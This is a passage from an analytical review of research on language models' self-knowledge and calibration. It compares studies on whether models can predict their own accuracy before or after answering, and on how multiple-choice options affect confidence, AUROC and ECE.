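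Moran and Whiting conclude that the explanations contain information about correctness that the final yes or no leaves out. They kept the regression crude, so a more sophisticated model should extract more from the same text. Their conclusion seems right, but the comparison favors the regression, which learned from graded examples of GPT-4o's own answers to MMLU-Pro questions, while GPT-4o got no feedback on how it was doing. That training seems to matter a lot, because when Moran and Whiting trained a regression on explanations from one question set and tested it on another, it mostly did no better than chance, except between closely related sets. So a developer could probably use GPT-4o's explanations to improve on its yes-rate, but would first need graded answers to similar questions. It's less clear that GPT-4o could have made better use of its own explanations.

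Surface features of the attempted answer helped less than features of the explanation (AUROC 0.657 against 0.706), and adding them to everything else raised the AUROC by only 0.011. This is a little surprising, but these features are only word counts and similar measures, and a reader who understood the answer might learn much more from it.

No one seems to have scored GPT-4o's yes-rates against its multiple-choice accuracy, but a hypothetical example shows how doing so could lower the AUROC. Suppose GPT-4o answers half of the stems correctly without the options, and seeing the options lets it answer 40% of the rest correctly, regardless of how confident it was. Its multiple-choice accuracy would be 70%. Two in seven of its correct answers would be to questions it got right only with the options, and its confidence on those would be no higher than on the ones it still got wrong, so the AUROC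 would fall from 0.63 to 0.59. The drop would be smaller if the options mostly helped on questions it was half sure about.

### Are the more confident models more accurate?

Moran and Whiting plotted each model's yes-rate against its accuracy and found a poor correlation overall, so the model that says yes more often may not be the better one. Their plots include MMLU-Pro, but they don't report a separate correlation for it.

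Pareto AI's earlier post, *LLM Metacognition*, reports a fitted line for 19 models on SQuAD without its passages. The slope is 0.097, so a ten-point difference on one axis goes with a difference of about one point on the other, and the relationship was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.5). With only 19 models, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

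The most likely problem with comparing how often models say "yes" is that they have different confidence thresholds for saying it. With the same threshold, the better models should say "yes" more often. According to the post, on these questions "Claude was cautious, GPT was eager." A cautious strong model can easily say "yes" as often as an eager weak one, or less often.

Using accuracy measured without the options probably doesn't explain the poor correlation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared free-text and multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU-Pro questions chosen to suit both formats, and most models ranked in a very similar order in both. Removing the options changes which questions a model gets right but seems to have much less effect on which models do best.

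### Problems with the test

The biggest concern is that Moran and Whiting didn't filter out stems that depend on their options, which are common in MMLU-Pro. They acknowledge that some of the material they removed may have been essential. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) used a stricter filter for its open-ended versions of MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Its filtering prompt excludes any question that contains wording like "Which of the following" or is otherwise unclear without the options.

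Stems that can't stand alone could make GPT-4o's self-knowledge look better than it is. Suppose half of the stems can stand alone, and a model gets 60% of those right but only 10% of the others. If it said yes to the first group and no to the second, its AUROC would be 0.77, even if it couldn't tell which facts it knew. GPT-4o scored well below that, so either it didn't reliably spot the stems that can't stand alone or they affected the grades less than in this example.

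They could also make it look worse. On a stem like the bromine question, GPT-4o might rightly say yes and still be marked wrong for a true answer that isn't the listed one. Without separate results for the self-contained stems, we can't tell which effect is larger. Part of the regression's success may come from detecting these stems, because one of its features is whether the question is a "which" question.

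Grading errors probably don't explain much of the weakness. If the judge had randomly flipped one grade in ten, with right and wrong answers equally common, the true AUROC would be about 0.67 instead of the observed 0.632. The judge would have had to flip more than a quarter of the grades to lower a true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.632.

Relying on one yes or no per question mainly weakens the comparisons between models. Moran and Whiting collected those replies at temperature 0, where a model gives its most likely reply nearly every time. A model that leans towards yes by 51 to 49 therefore gives the same reply as one that is certain. The consensus predictor uses these single replies, so averaging more replies from each model might have improved it. GPT-4o's own score avoids this problem because it comes from 20 replies per question.

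GPT-4o's results may also not generalize to other models. Its accuracy and how often it said yes were typical of the group, but it may not have been typical in how well its replies predicted which questions it got right. Its AUROC also varied with the question set, and was 0.731 on SQuAD without the passages. The newer models in the study also explained their replies, and the prompt didn't tell them not to work out the answer there, so a higher AUROC for one of them could come from solving the question in the explanation.

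### Evidence from newer models

The closest evidence on newer models comes from questions that never had options. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, showed GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a question, told them not to solve it, and asked how confident they were, from 0 to 100%, that they could. Because no options followed, the models could only be predicting their accuracy without them. This makes the task similar to judging a self-contained multiple-choice stem, although the questions are different.

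On 750 TriviaQA questions, the AUROC was 0.567 for GPT-5.4 and 0.656 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The margin of error was about 0.05 for each, so GPT-5.4 was barely distinguishable from chance. GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.632 on MMLU-Pro falls between the two, which suggests that its weak result isn't due only to its being an older model.

Kale asked for percentages, so the results also show calibration, which can't be measured from yes/no replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.071, against 0.195 for GPT-5.4. Claude's stated confidence was therefore fairly close to its accuracy on average, but it didn't help much in predicting which questions Claude would miss.

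Kale's larger study, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), added five open models. On factual questions, these models' advance confidence had AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.67, with the largest model, Qwen3-32B, scoring highest. The paper also lists results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three sets of factual questions, but these results and their margins of error match the earlier TriviaQA figures to two decimal places, so counting them as a replication would be unwise.

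This larger study includes one multiple-choice set, CommonsenseQA. Kale doesn't say whether the options were visible at the confidence stage, but the model receives "the same problem again" at the answering stage, which suggests that it saw the options both times. Kale also averages the results with those from two other reasoning sets, so they wouldn't show how well confidence predicts correct answers on CommonsenseQA alone.

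Some models may be better at predicting their own success than their stated confidence suggests. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions without options and asked, "Can you answer this question correctly?" They measured token confidence, computed from the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", rather than verbalised confidence. For Qwen2.5 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 for the smallest to 0.82 for the largest, which had 32 billion parameters. Kale used different questions and models, so the higher top score here doesn't by itself show that token probabilities are the better measure.

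*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition (2026)* asks a model for its percentage chance of being right in a separate prompt from the one where it answers. But the confidence prompt shows the options before the space for the percentage, so the model can compare them before it gives a number. Deleting the options from that prompt, while keeping them in the answering prompt, would test whether a model can forecast its multiple-choice accuracy from the question alone. No published study appears to have done this.

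## Does asking for confidence before the answer reduce overconfidence?

Asking for confidence before the answer sometimes reduces overconfidence. In one study, models from 2024 were less overconfident on hard questions when they predicted their score before answering. In another, newer models usually gave slightly better confidence estimates after answering than before. The studies differ enough that both results can be right, but together they count against any general rule that asking earlier is better.

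The usual baseline is the confidence a model states along with its answer, with the options in view. Michael and colleagues reported averages of 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but these are only a rough guide to that baseline because they include the age-at-death task and HaluEval, in which the models judged answers supplied by someone else. The size and direction of the gap depended on the questions. On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, the models got 58.6% right and tended to be overconfident. On SciQ and on reading questions from the SAT, all the models except the small Llama 3.1 8B were consistently underconfident. A method that simply lowers stated confidence will therefore seem to help on hard tests and hurt on easy ones.

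### Ten questions at a time

In Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, Xu and colleagues used one prompt to ask a model to estimate its score on ten questions and a separate prompt to ask for its answers. Both prompts told the model not to explain itself. If the model estimates 7 and gets 4 right, its confidence on that batch is 70% and its accuracy is 40%. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on high-school and college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and on expert questions in the same subjects from GPQA.

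The model could probably see the options when it stated its confidence, before it answered. The paper's appendix prints the confidence and answering prompts with the same placeholder for the question. In the answering prompt, the placeholder must include the options, because the model replies with letters. The simplest reading is that it holds the same text in the confidence prompt, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

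Xu and colleagues compared the method with several others. The ordinary prompt asks for an answer and a confidence in it. A fairer comparison is the "quiz-like" prompt, which also asks for a count over ten questions, but after the model has answered them. These are GPT-4o's expected calibration errors (ECE) on GPQA, in percentage points:

| GPQA subject | Ordinary prompt | Ten questions, answers first | Ten questions, estimate only |
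|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 43.4 | 32.2 | 21.1 |
| Chemistry | 48.5 | 30.6 | 16.1 |
| Biology | 20.1 | 21.4 | 10.0 |

The answer-free method cut ECE by at least half in every subject compared with the ordinary prompt. But in physics and chemistry, about half of that improvement came from switching to a count over ten questions, and only the rest came from not answering first.

GPT-4o did become less confident in the answer-free run. Its average estimate fell from 71% to 58% in physics and from 69% to 51% in chemistry, while its accuracy barely changed. The evidence from biology is less convincing. The estimate fell 7 points, from 80% to 73%, but accuracy also happened to be 7 points higher (five questions out of 70), which accounts for half of the apparent drop in overconfidence.

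On the easier MMLU subjects, the answer-free method changed GPT-4o's estimates by 4 points or less, so it didn't lower confidence equally across all subjects. Over all nine subjects, it lowered the estimates by 5 points on average. Subtracting 5 points from every quiz-like estimate would have reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17 points to 13, nearly as good as the 12 points that the answer-free method achieved. On GPQA alone, though, subtracting 5 points would have left a gap of 22 points, compared with 12 for the answer-free method.

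Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet responded less selectively to the answer-free prompt. On college biology, where both got about 90% right, switching from the ordinary prompt to the answer-free one raised ECE from 1.4 to 17.1 points for Llama and from 4.2 to 17.1 for Claude. If all of that error was underconfidence, both models' average confidence was about 73%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can cause underconfidence on easy tasks, and they suggest that these two models report a standard level of confidence regardless of the question.

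Four more open models, including Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B, were also less confident on hard questions when they estimated their confidence before answering. On GPQA physics, their estimates were 7 to 28 points lower. The estimates were still far too high, with ECEs between 19 and 37 points.

Xu and colleagues also repeated the GPT-4o test with the questions in random order and with five questions per prompt, and concluded that neither change made a substantial difference. The answer-free estimates still had a lower ECE than the quiz-like ones in all three GPQA subjects, but with five questions per prompt the advantage shrank from 14.5 points to 2.8 in chemistry and grew from 11.4 to 28.6 in biology. This makes it hard to predict the result with one question per prompt.

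A smaller test used questions that never had options, so GPT-4o must have been judging from the question alone. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it got 36% right. Its average confidence was 78% when it answered first and 25% when it only estimated, so it went from 42 points overconfident to 11 points underconfident. The paper reports an ECE of 6.0 points for the estimates made without answering. That can't be correct if the 25% and 36% figures are, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On 100 questions from NaturalQuestions, GPT-4o got 74% right, and its average confidence was 78% when it answered first and 75% when it only estimated, so there was little overconfidence to remove.

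### An error in the headline figure

Averaging GPT-4o's scores across the nine subjects shows that the answer-free method reduced its ECE by 43% compared with the ordinary prompt, from 23.2 to 13.2 points. Xu and colleagues report a reduction of 58.4%, which matches the averages of 33.2 and 13.8 in their results table. But the table seems to have swapped GPT-4o's averages with Claude 3 Sonnet's, because each model's printed averages match the other's subject scores. The version published in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics has the same table and claim.

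Averaging the subject scores again gives these ECEs, in percentage points:

| Method | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 27.0 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| Several guesses, each with a probability | 17.2 | 16.3 | 21.7 |
| Ten questions, answers first | 24.7 | 38.7 | 17.9 |
| Ten questions, estimate only | 14.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 |

The answer-free method still has the lowest average for all three models. The correction matters most for the comparison with the quiz-like prompt, where GPT-4o's reduction is stated as 63.8% in the text but is 26% when calculated from the subject scores.

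The corrected averages also show that models can become less overconfident while still giving an answer. For Llama and Claude, asking for several guesses with a probability for each gave most of the improvement that skipping the answer did, perhaps because the models then accounted for other answers that might be right. It did little for GPT-4o.

### One question at a time

Kale's *Future Confidence Distillation* compares confidence before and after answering on single questions. The first prompt tells the model not to solve the problem, but to think briefly about how complex it is, how many steps it needs and what could go wrong, and then give its confidence as a percentage. The model then solves the problem, and a third prompt asks for the probability that its answer is correct. CommonsenseQA is the only multiple-choice dataset of the nine, and its options were probably visible throughout,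 so in this study, too, the first estimate probably comes before the answer but after the options.

| Models | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Factual | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| | Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Factual | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
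| | Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Five open models (average) | Factual | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| | Logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| | Mathematics | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Confidence stated after answering was better on both measures in most rows, but usually not by much. Kale reports the largest improvement in mathematics, where the average AUROC of the two commercial models rose from 0.61 to 0.77 and their ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21. Nearly all of the AUROC gain came from Claude, which rose from chance to 0.79. GPT-5.4 and the open models gained only 0.03 each. Working through a mathematics problem plausibly reveals whether the model can solve it, but the evidence that this happens more in mathematics than in other subjects comes mainly from one model.

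Claude's logic results are in doubt. The overlap with Kale's *Beyond Calibration* extends beyond the factual questions. For the two commercial models, all but two of the figures above match that paper's to two decimal places, even though the mathematics questions reportedly came from three standard collections in one paper and from the Mathematics Stack Exchange website in the other. One of the two mismatches reverses a finding. In *Beyond Calibration*, Claude's ECE on logic rises after answering, from 0.34 to 0.47, instead of falling to 0.27. Its Brier score there also worsens, from 0.32 to 0.46, which fits the higher ECE. The other mismatch is GPT-5.4's ECE on logic before answering, which is 0.48 instead of 0.38 and makes its improvement larger. Claude's AUROC on logic falls in both papers, so answering first seems to have made its confidence less informative there, whichever ECE is right.

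*Beyond Calibration* also tested the models in Marathi. Translating the questions changed ECE by about 0.05 at most, and confidence after answering kept roughly the same advantage. Results differed on 201 new questions that native speakers wrote about local news events. GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.42 before answering to 0.29 after, and Claude's fell from 0.38 to 0.26, but their AUROCs rose only from 0.52 to 0.58 and from 0.56 to 0.62. Answering had barely changed either model's ECE on English trivia, so it seems to have helped calibration most on questions the models knew little about. Kale warns that the local questions also differ from the translated ones in other ways, so their subject matter may not fully explain the difference in results.

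None of these figures directly measures whether the models became less confident. The best evidence on that is Kale's analysis of 200 wrong answers from *Beyond Calibration*, which found that confidence in them generally fell after the models had answered. Where a model had made up facts, for example, its average confidence was 84% before answering and 76% after. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, models that had answered first gave higher estimates.

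### Does owning an answer raise confidence?

A model that rates an answer it has just given might be more confident because the answer is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this on MMLU with six open models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, which saw the options throughout. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns labelled as the user's or the assistant's. The researchers put an answer, such as "B", either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They then asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. They repeated this for all four options, so three quarters of the answers were wrong.

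When the answer was in the assistant's turn, the models' stated percentages were 18 points higher on average. When the models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points. The difference varied greatly between models. For percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, the one commercial model in the study, it was 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases.

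The effect doesn't seem to depend on seeing the options. In a version of MMLU without options, the six open models still gave percentages 16.5 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The effect also isn't what one would expect if the models were mainly trying to please the user, since that should raise their confidence in the user's answers.

Two features of the design limit how well the result applies to ordinary use. First, the wording and the position of the answer changed together. The prompt asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so the wording might matter as much as the turn in which the answer appeared. Second, the model hadn't chosen the answers itself, so the experiment leaves out any good reasons for confidence that a model may have after working through a problem. It measures the effect of telling a model that an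 answer is its own, which may be larger or smaller than the effect of having produced it.

Moving the answer to the user's message didn't remove the overconfidence, either. Because exactly one of the four options is correct, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's message.

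Ownership is still a plausible reason why the answer-free method worked. The quiz-like prompt has the model estimate its score just after writing ten answers, whereas under the answer-free prompt it has written no answers that could bias the estimate. Xu and colleagues propose instead that producing answers dominates the model's processing, so it defaults to a typical confidence level, but they say the mechanism remains unclear. Their results fit either explanation.

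Xu and colleagues also told the model to answer as an expert or a layman, then asked how many of the questions such a person could answer. The estimates were higher for the expert than for the layman, while the model's accuracy stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues treat this as a bias in the model's confidence, but a layman probably would get fewer questions right, so a lower estimate is a reasonable reply to that prompt. The mismatch arises because the model kept answering as well as before. In a second test, the prompt gave the model a race, gender and age, and asked how many questions the model itself could answer. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet underestimated their scores for every group, while GPT-4o's estimates stayed closer to its accuracy. These underestimates are harder to defend, because race, gender and age should not affect how much the model knows.

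### How both results can hold

The most important difference is probably the number of questions in each estimate. Suppose a model can predict that it will get about four in ten GPQA chemistry questions right, but not which four. If the prompt covers ten questions, it can answer "4" and be well calibrated. If the prompt covers one question, it has to give "40%" every time to be equally well calibrated, and models seldom give such low figures for a single question. The model has the same information in both cases, but can express it more easily as a count. Grouped estimates don't rank individual questions, so the answer-free results don't conflict with Kale's finding that confidence separates right from wrong answers slightly better after the model has answered.

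The model's output before it rates itself may matter almost as much. In *Beyond Calibration*, the models reasoned step by step and then saw their full answer when they gave their second confidence. They had a reason to lower it if a calculation went wrong or a paragraph hedged between two names, whereas a list of ten letters would give them very little to check. If the quiz-like prompt produced mostly bare letters, the models would have had the disadvantage of rating their own answers and almost none of the benefit of having worked them out. Claude 3 Sonnet's results on GPQA physics look like an extreme case. It got about a quarter of the questions right either way, but its ECE implies that it predicted roughly nine correct answers out of ten after answering and about four before.

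Kale's second prompt may also have weakened the effect of ownership. It repeats the question and the model's reply under the heading "Your answer". If that text was in the user's message, as seems likely from the prompt, the answer was labelled as the model's but didn't appear in the model's own turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed both cues together, so we can't tell from their results how much of the effect would remain with the label alone.

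The choice of baseline makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Most of the large effects reported for the answer-free method come from comparing it with the ordinary prompt, which differs in format as well as timing. Compared with the quiz-like prompt, the method lowered GPT-4o's average ECE by less than 5 points. Kale's comparison in *Future Confidence Distillation* is closer to a pure test of timing, although only the first of its two prompts tells the model to consider what might go wrong.

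The models also differ in age, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation. Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024, while Kale's two commercial models are from 2026. Newer models may be better at spotting their own mistakes, which would favor asking afterwards. But Kale's open models, which include some from 2024, also did slightly better when asked after answering.

Asking for confidence before the answer takes less computation, an advantage that doesn't depend on calibration. Kale estimates that asking afterwards takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as much, because the model has to write the answer first. This matters when a system uses confidence to decide whether to answer at all. If the system needs the answer anyway, asking afterwards adds only one short query. It is then probably the better choice for single questions, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the answer in the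 user's message for that query.

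## What do the options themselves add to a model's confidence?

In experiments that pose the same questions with and without options, adding the options usually raises a model's accuracy a lot but seems to change its stated confidence much less. Xu et al. and Kale varied when a model states its confidence, but the options were probably visible throughout, so their results can't isolate the effect of the options.

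### Keeping a question or passing it on

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, measured confidence without asking models to report it. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximize the number of questions the pair gets right. A model that can tell which questions it would miss should pass those on and answer the rest.

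Before the game, a baseline test on all the questions shows which ones the model can answer. The game prompt then includes a constructed record of the teammate's results in an earlier round, so the model can judge how good the teammate is. Like a yes/no reply, the model's choice to keep a question shows only whether its confidence is above or below a threshold.

Ackerman used two sets of questions, each in two formats:

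| | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientific reasoning (447 questions)** | GPQA, its original form | GPSA, a short-answer version |
| **Short factual questions (500 questions)** | SimpleMC, with distractors written by Claude Opus 4 | SimpleQA, its original form |

In the multiple-choice versions, the model saw the options when it decided whether to keep the question, and it gave its decision and its answer in the same reply. In the short-answer versions, it saw no options.

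An interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going*, compares 11 models' accuracy in the game with their baseline accuracy. Eight models gained more accuracy than chance would explain on GPQA, but only two did on SimpleQA. Several of the models that had failed on SimpleQA's factual questions succeeded when the questions came with options. Removing the options from GPQA's reasoning questions made success much rarer. These results suggest that models need to see the options to know whether they can answer.

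### Why the accuracy gains were misleading

A model's accuracy gain also depends on how readily it passes questions on and whether it gives the same answers in the game as in the baseline test. Suppose a model gets 250 of 500 questions right in the baseline test. In the game, it keeps 245 of those, along with 225 of the 250 it got wrong. If its answers stay the same, it is right on 52% of the 470 questions it keeps, a gain of only 2 percentage points. If it changes some answers and ends up with ten fewer correct, it is right on 235 of the 470, and the gain disappears.

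The model's choices were still informative, because it passed on 10% of the questions it had got wrong and only 2% of those it had got right. The interim report measures this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the model keeps exactly the questions it got right in the baseline test and 0 if its choices are unrelated to those results. The model in the example scored 0.17.

By this measure, most models showed some self-knowledge on all four sets of questions, and the formats differed much less. The highest score was 0.32. A model that got half the questions right and kept half of them would reach that score by keeping 66% of the questions it got right and 34% of those it got wrong, for an AUROC of 0.66.

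Changed answers help explain why accuracy gains were much rarer on SimpleQA. Ackerman found that models changed their baseline answer on nearly 30% of the questions they kept. An unsure model that guesses again has at least a 25% chance of being right with four options, but almost none when it must recall an obscure fact. Changing an answer was therefore more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one on SimpleQA. The interim report attributes DeepSeek's failure there to this, while GPT-4o kept too many questions and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet passed on too many.

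The options may also affect the threshold. Models tended to keep too many of the reasoning questions, especially without options. The interim report suggests that seeing the options may trigger a strong signal that the model doesn't know the answer. This could happen, for example, when the model's result matches none of them.

Ackerman extends the analysis to 17 models and adjusts for surface features such as question length. The highest adjusted correlation was 0.3, and the difference between formats was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). This is weak evidence that the formats are equivalent, since a modest difference could easily produce the same result.

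Two features of the comparison make it harder to interpret. First, Ackerman excluded short-answer questions that models declined to answer in the baseline test, usually citing ignorance. These may have been the questions where the models could most easily tell that they didn't know the answer, so excluding them could make the short-answer results look worse. Second, lucky guesses should lower the correlation in the multiple-choice versions. If the correlation was about as high with options anyway, the options may have given the models useful information that offset the effect of lucky guesses.

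### Adding distractors to factual questions

Chhikara (*Mind the Confidence Gap*, 2025) compared the two formats by asking nine models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, four Llama models, Gemma 2 9B and QwQ 32B. They answered 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, 2,922 from FaVIQ (based on questions people really asked) and 1,000 from TriviaQA.

Each model answered every question once without options and once with four, consisting of the correct answer and three distractors written by GPT-4o mini. The prompt with options guaranteed that one of them was correct. In both formats, the model gave its answer and then its confidence in that answer, so this was retrospective confidence. These are the results for four of the models:

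| Questions | Model | Accuracy without options | Accuracy with options | ECE without options | ECE with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 35% | 73% | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 65% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 13% | 56% | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 5% | 44% | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| FaVIQ | GPT-4o | 56% | 81% | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 55% | 80% | 0.36 | 0.06 |
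| | Llama 3 70B | 45% | 73% | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 31% | 59% | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 90% | 96% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 95% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 83% | 91% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 67% | 79% | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Options raised accuracy for every model on every set of questions. They also lowered ECE in 25 of the 27 comparisons, all except GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on TriviaQA. The smallest models had the largest relative gains in accuracy but remained badly calibrated on the harder questions.

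Chhikara took the idea of giving models options from psychology, where researchers have reduced people's overconfidence by having them consider alternatives. In models, options seem to narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy mostly by raising accuracy. Confidence barely changes, though it should fall if options worked on models in the same way.

The results table doesn't include average confidence, but accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE) gives an upper limit on it. The sum equals average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. When GPT-4o was given options on SimpleQA, its accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, while the sum fell from 80% to 77%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the sum is 82% in both formats. Across the nine models, accuracy on SimpleQA rose by 38 to 45 points, while the sum changed by at most 9 points. These are rough estimates, partly because the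 models declined to answer some questions when they had no options.

The prompts may have kept confidence steady, because they contain the same six worked examples with the same confidence scores whether or not options are shown. For instance, "Paris" gets 91 as the capital of France in both formats. A model that copies this pattern would give similar scores in both formats, so the options might have a larger effect on confidence if the prompt had no examples.

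The scores in the prompt's examples might also explain the two exceptions on TriviaQA. Chhikara suggests that options inflate confidence on easy questions, but this can't fully explain GPT-4o's result. With options, GPT-4o got only 4.5% of the questions wrong, so its ECE would have been 0.045 if it had stated 100% confidence every time. Its actual ECE was 0.083, so it must have been underconfident on some questions. None of the examples has a score above 91, which may have kept GPT-4o from giving higher scores.

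### Luck and recognition

The guessing formula given earlier shows how much of the rise in accuracy could be luck. GPT-4o got 35% of the SimpleQA questions right without options. Guessing at random among four options on the rest would raise that to 51%, but it scored 73%. Luck could account for about 16 of the 38 points it gained. Guessing would have raised Llama 3 8B from 5% to 29%, but it scored 44%.

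The rest of the gain presumably comes from recognizing the correct answer, ruling out distractors, or picking up cues in how GPT-4o mini wrote them. Chhikara checked distractors for more than 500 questions by hand and found them plausible, but plausible distractors can still provide cues if they consistently differ from the correct answer in, for example, length or level of detail.

Models also sometimes answer a question correctly without options but incorrectly with them. GPT-4o did this on 137 SimpleQA questions and did the reverse on 1,569. A distractor may have misled it on some of the 137, and others may just reflect the kind of inconsistency that Ackerman observed.

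A model's stated confidence should be 25% when it guesses at random among four options and much higher when it recognizes the answer. If stated confidence reflected recognition, it should be higher when a model is shown the correct answer than when it is shown a wrong one.

Kim and Kang tested this without showing a list of options. They inserted an answer in place of the model's own guess and asked the model only for the probability that it was correct. The inserted answer was either correct or a wrong answer another model had given to the same question. The model's stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for wrong answers that the model itself had given.

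This result comes from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may do better. Judging a single answer is also harder in one way than choosing from a list, because the model has nothing to compare it with. A model that gives "tungsten" 85% and "tantalum" 80% when it sees each alone might still reliably choose tungsten when it sees both. Recognition could therefore raise accuracy without changing stated confidence much.

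### Competing candidates

Options could also lower confidence by presenting plausible alternatives. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, tested a version of this idea on questions without options, using distractors the model wrote itself. They suspected that when a model knows little about a topic, merely putting a claim in the prompt makes the model more confident that the claim is true. Such a model might give a 60% chance that a person was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that the same person was born in 1990.

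Their method starts after the model has answered. The model generates several alternative answers and rates each one in a separate prompt. The researchers then divide its confidence in the original answer by its total confidence in all the candidates:

$$\text{normalized confidence} = \frac{c_0}{\max(1,\; c_0 + w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots)}$$

Here $c_0$ is the confidence in the original answer and $c_1$, $c_2$ and so on are the confidences in the distractors. The weights $w$, which run from 0 to 1, come from a separate language model and reduce the influence of distractors that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer. If a model gives 90% to tungsten, 60% to tantalum and 30% to rhenium, and all the weights are 1, the total is 180% and its confidence in tungsten falls to 50%. If the total is below 100%, the confidence in the original answer doesn't change.

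In a preliminary test with Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, the total was higher on average for questions the model got wrong than for those it got right, which supports the suggestibility hypothesis. Dividing by the total improved both calibration and discrimination for all six models in the main experiments:

| Questions | Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
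| TriviaQA | Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The paper calls these scores verbalised confidence, but they are token confidence in the sense used here, because the researchers asked the model whether an answer was correct and used the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no".

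They also tested the method on SimpleQA, using confidence that the models stated as a number. The ECE was 0.21 for both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.34 and 0.54 respectively when the models listed several guesses with probabilities in a single prompt. Compared with that single prompt, the AUROC fell slightly for GPT-4.1, from 0.63 to 0.61, and rose slightly for Gemini, from 0.57 to 0.60. In this test, the method made the models better calibrated but not clearly better at identifying their mistakes.

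The full method averages the normalized confidence with the share of repeated answers that agree with the original. When the models stated their confidence as a number, this lowered the ECE to 0.16 for GPT-4.1 and 0.08 for Gemini. The extra improvement comes from checking the model's consistency, so it isn't evidence about the effect of distractors.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin had the model rate each candidate separately because a model that sees all the candidates together can use arithmetic to make its percentages add up to 100%, which hides any suggestibility. Their results therefore don't show that an ordinary list of options would have the same effect. Chhikara's models did see the candidates together, and their confidence hardly changed, although the examples in the prompts may be partly responsible. Reading a list may not make a model weigh the alternatives when it only has to rate the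 answer it chose.

Asking for a probability for every candidate answer may improve a model's calibration. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which models gave probabilities that added up to 100% across the candidates. This lowered the ECE and Brier score on several sets of questions, especially for smaller models. But Qwen3 4B did worse by both measures on OlympiadBench, a set of mathematical reasoning problems.

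Competition between correct answers can also lower a model's confidence when it shouldn't. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), accuracy rose with the number of correct answers a question had, but most measures of confidence fell. If a stem allows several correct answers, such as "What is one function of the liver?", a model that sees only the stem might divide its confidence among them. If just one of those answers appears in the options, seeing the list could make the model more confident by ruling out the others.

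### Forecasts across formats

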